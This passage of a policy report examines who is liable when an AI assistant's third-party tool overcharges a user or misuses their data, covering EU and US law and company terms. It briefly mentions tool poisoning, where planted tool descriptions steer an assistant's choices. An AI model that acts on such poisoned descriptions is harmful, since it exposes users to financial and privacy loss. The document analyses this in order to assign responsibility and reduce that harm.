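OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that users use apps at their own risk and are "solely responsible" for the actions they take through them. Users also authorise OpenAI to send relevant parts of their content to the app's developer, and OpenAI disclaims responsibility for the data after that. The terms advise users not to enable an app unless they trust it and have read its terms and privacy policy. That advice would not have helped in the hotel case, because the privacy policy did not mention the marketing.

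The limits on liability depend on where the user lives. The table compares Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the version it uses in the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland, and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK.

| Terms | Third-party services | Limit on the company's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general version | At the user's own risk | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater |
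| Anthropic, EEA and Switzerland | At the user's own risk | Keeps legal rights to a service that is of satisfactory quality and as described |
| OpenAI Europe, consumers | OpenAI "not responsible" | No fixed cap, and a promise of reasonable skill and care |
| OpenAI Europe, business use | OpenAI "not responsible" | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |

A $60 loss is below every cap in the table, so the disclaimers matter more than the caps. If ChatGPT kept choosing a tool after many people had reported it for overcharging, a European user could argue that OpenAI failed to use reasonable care. OpenAI would reply that the tool is a third-party service. The user's argument would be much weaker if they were the first victim, because OpenAI would have had no warning.

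### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Software now clearly counts as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. Member states must put the rules into national law by 9 December 2026.

The new directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old one covered those placed before that date, so neither covered a product launched on the day itself. A correction published in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026". A tool launched earlier stays under the old rules, although a later update that substantially changes its function and risks may count as a new product.

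The directive covers only some kinds of loss.

| Loss caused by a defective tool | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The $60 overcharge | No, because it is purely financial |
| The undisclosed use of the reason for travel | No, though data protection law still applies |
| A user's family photos, deleted with no other copy | Yes |
| A company's booking records, deleted | No, because the data are for professional use |
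| Water damage at home after a tool switches off the heating | Yes |

If the tool had deleted the photos, the developer would be liable as the manufacturer of a defective product. A hobbyist who gives away open-source code outside any business is exempt, unless they take personal data in exchange and use it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

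Whether the assistant's maker would also be liable depends on how closely the tool is tied to the assistant. Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer is liable for someone else's defective component if the manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the directive, merely making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands does not count as consent, but a company that sells a smart television as including a video app is liable for defects in that app, even if the customer has to download it from another company's website.

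A server that the user adds by its address looks like a mere technical possibility. A plugin that OpenAI reviewed, listed and suggested in the conversation is closer to the television app. OpenAI could answer that it presents plugins as other companies' products and that a suggestion is only a recommendation. Both positions are untested because no court has yet applied these rules to any product.

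The user could also claim that the assistant was defective. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, which would include tools with poisoned descriptions. A manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence would be difficult to use for tool poisoning, because Invariant Labs described it publicly in April 2025.

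A directory has a separate, narrower liability if it lets consumers make contracts with traders. It is liable only if both of these are true:

- It presents the product so that an average consumer would think the platform, or a trader under its control, supplies it.
- It fails to name a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

OpenAI's identity checks should make naming the developer easy, though a developer outside the EU may have no representative there.

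Where the directive applies, a company cannot use its terms to exclude or cap these claims. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, which could include the tool definitions in the model's context. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the user only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can then try to rebut that.

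The directive treats software, but not information, as a product, which creates an uncertainty specific to skills. A skill that contains code should qualify as a product, but a folder of plain instructions could count as either software or information, because an assistant acts on it while people read it as text.

### Data, security and ranking rules in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the user the best remedy for the undisclosed marketing. A company that decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller" and must tell people its purposes. The booking company is clearly a controller. The user can complain to a regulator and can claim compensation for actual harm, including distress, but not for the breach alone.

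OpenAI's developer terms describe OpenAI and the developer as separate controllers. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* quotes a similar statement from Anthropic, that it "does not control, and is not responsible for" third parties' data practices. Such statements do not determine a company's role under the GDPR, which depends on what the company does.

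In the *Fashion ID* case (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held a shopping website jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook through an embedded "Like" button, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. Similarly, if an assistant tells a booking company why a user is travelling, the assistant's maker might share responsibility for sending that information, but not for the company's later use of it in marketing. The analogy is imperfect because the user asked for the booking, whereas the website's visitors had not asked it to contact Facebook.

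The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security rather than compensation. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents:

1. An early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem.
2. A fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. A final report, due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the notification for an incident.

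Most of the act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. An attacker's use of a flaw in an installed MCP server could trigger a report, but an honest pricing error or secret marketing would not. The act covers a purely remote service only if a product needs it to function and the product's manufacturer designed it or had it designed, so many third-party remote tools may fall outside the act.

EU ranking rules might help the user find out why the model picked this tool, but they would not provide compensation for the loss. A 2019 regulation requires platforms that connect businesses with consumers to explain the main factors behind their rankings, and consumer law requires online marketplaces to do the same for search results. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the 2019 regulation as part of a wider simplification.

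These rules fit a directory's list of plugins fairly well, provided the directory is a kind of platform that they cover. It is less clear whether they cover a choice that a model makes inside a conversation. The 2019 regulation defines ranking broadly, whatever technology produces it, which supports including the model's choice. But the assistant may show the user only the result from one tool and no list, which weakens the case. OpenAI partially explains the model's choice by publishing a list of inputs to it, but does not give their weights. Under its developer terms, OpenAI does not promise any particular placement, including in ChatGPT's suggestions.

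### The position in the United States

Federal law bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A developer that quotes $120 and charges $180, or hides its use of personal data, could break either rule. But only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce this law, so a user would have to sue under state consumer law, which often allows private claims.

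A platform can also break the federal rule through charges in other companies' apps. In *FTC v. Amazon* (2016), a federal court found that Amazon had unfairly billed parents for in-app purchases their children made without the parents' informed consent. Many of the apps came from outside developers, but Amazon processed the payments and kept a share.

The booking case is different because the developer took the money. OpenAI requires customers to pay on the developer's site, which keeps it further from Amazon's position. Its own payment products, Instant Checkout and ChatGPT Wallet, might bring it closer, depending on who charges the card and who gets a share of the payment.

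OpenAI's descriptions of its checks could also lead to a deception claim. The company gives some plugins a badge for quality and reliability, but its service terms state that third-party apps are "not developed or verified by OpenAI". A user who relied on the badge could argue that the terms contradict it. Such a claim would require evidence that the tool had a badge and that the badge misled people.

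Other areas of US law offer the user less.

| Area | Settled | Only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Defect claims generally do not cover purely financial loss | Whether an assistant or a remote tool is a product |
| Marketplaces | Courts have disagreed about Amazon's liability for goods from outside sellers | Whether a directory of software is comparable |
| Agency | A program can form a contract for the person using it | Whether the assistant's maker owes the user an agent's duty of loyalty |

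In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go forward to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The case involved a teenager's death, and the parties agreed to settle before trial, so it offers little guidance on liability for a small financial loss such as a $60 overcharge.

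Agency law would help the user most if it required the assistant to choose a tool in the user's interest. A human travel agent who took a secret commission for choosing a more expensive hotel would normally break such a duty. A model is not a legal person, so the duty would have to fall on its maker. Loyal Agents, a project that reviews AI companies' terms, found no express clause in Anthropic's consumer terms denying that Anthropic is the user's agent or owes the user a duty of loyalty. A user could therefore still argue that the duty exists, but the lack of a denial doesn't create it. Anthropic's directory terms do deny an agency relationship, but only between Anthropic and the developer.

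For a small overcharge, disputing the charge with the card company is usually more practical than suing. Federal law lets credit-card holders challenge billing errors, including a wrong amount, within 60 days of the statement. Under OpenAI's terms for its agentic features, users should monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the payment provider.

### Official guidance

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance for organisations that adopt MCP in May 2026. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns about servers that change after approval, and its recommendations include:

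- Choose servers that somebody still maintains, and give their code the strictest available audit.
- Run servers locally when they handle private data.
- Restrict outgoing connections to approved addresses.
- Record every tool call, with its exact inputs and the identities involved.

The last of these would help most in the booking case because the record would show whether the developer or the model got the price wrong, though it would not reveal the secret marketing.

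The guidance does not bind private companies. The NSA wrote it mainly for national security systems, the Department of War and defence contractors, and offers it without guarantees. For advice on AI agents in general, it refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre.

The US standards body NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and began a narrower initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. A customer can make any of this guidance binding by writing it into a contract. A court might also treat it as evidence of what a careful business would do, which would matter most in a claim against a company that kept no logs.

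### Who should bear the duty?

The case for making developers pay is that they control what their tools do. The booking company set the price, charged the card and decided to keep the data, and it could have prevented both losses at little cost. Developers also write the descriptions that lead models to call their tools, so making them pay for false descriptions would reduce the profit from exaggeration. But if only the developer has to pay, users get nothing when the developer is anonymous, abroad or insolvent, and the platform has little reason to stop its model from choosing such developers.

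Platforms are easier to find and can afford to pay. They decide which tools to list, what information the model sees and whether a tool's past failures make it less likely to be chosen. They can also gain from a wider choice of tools, which makes their assistants more useful. Because a platform sees complaints from many users, it can notice repeated overcharging that a single user would miss.

Platform liability is problematic because a directory cannot inspect a remote server's code or stored data. A platform that had to pay for every hidden fault might list only large, well-known companies and exclude honest small developers. Liability that depends on how a platform presents its tools could also discourage safety checks, since a company that reviews and endorses a tool looks more responsible than one that does neither. Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the platform's duty on whether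 it chose the tool rather than on how much it checked.

Businesses that deploy assistants are a third candidate. If a travel agency had offered the assistant to its customers, it could have approved the three tools, negotiated with their developers and kept logs. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer for wrong information from its website chatbot, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case concerned the airline's own chatbot and its own fares, so it offers less support for blaming a business for an outside developer's hidden conduct. A small agency may also know no more about a remote tool than its customers do. Someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude at home has no deploying business to claim from.

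No single party can prevent all of these losses, so it makes sense to divide responsibility by cause. The tool's developer should pay first for overcharging and hidden data use. The platform should pay when its model caused the error, or when it kept offering a tool after credible complaints. It should also pay when its model chose a tool the user had not named and the platform cannot identify a developer the user can realistically claim from. The EU directive takes this approach to platforms, and this last rule would extend it to financial losses. It would also give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to check whether developers can pay, as well as who they are. A business that deploys the model should answer to its customers for the tools it approved, then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

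Such a division would work only if someone could establish what caused the loss. MCP's maintainers and several framework vendors have already rejected reports of weaknesses by saying another party was responsible, and a user with no record of the call could get the same response when disputing a $60 charge. Assistants' makers should therefore have to keep a record of each call, its result and the tool definitions given to the model, and provide a copy to any user who disputes a charge. The records would contain private data, so the makers would also need to limit how long they kept them.
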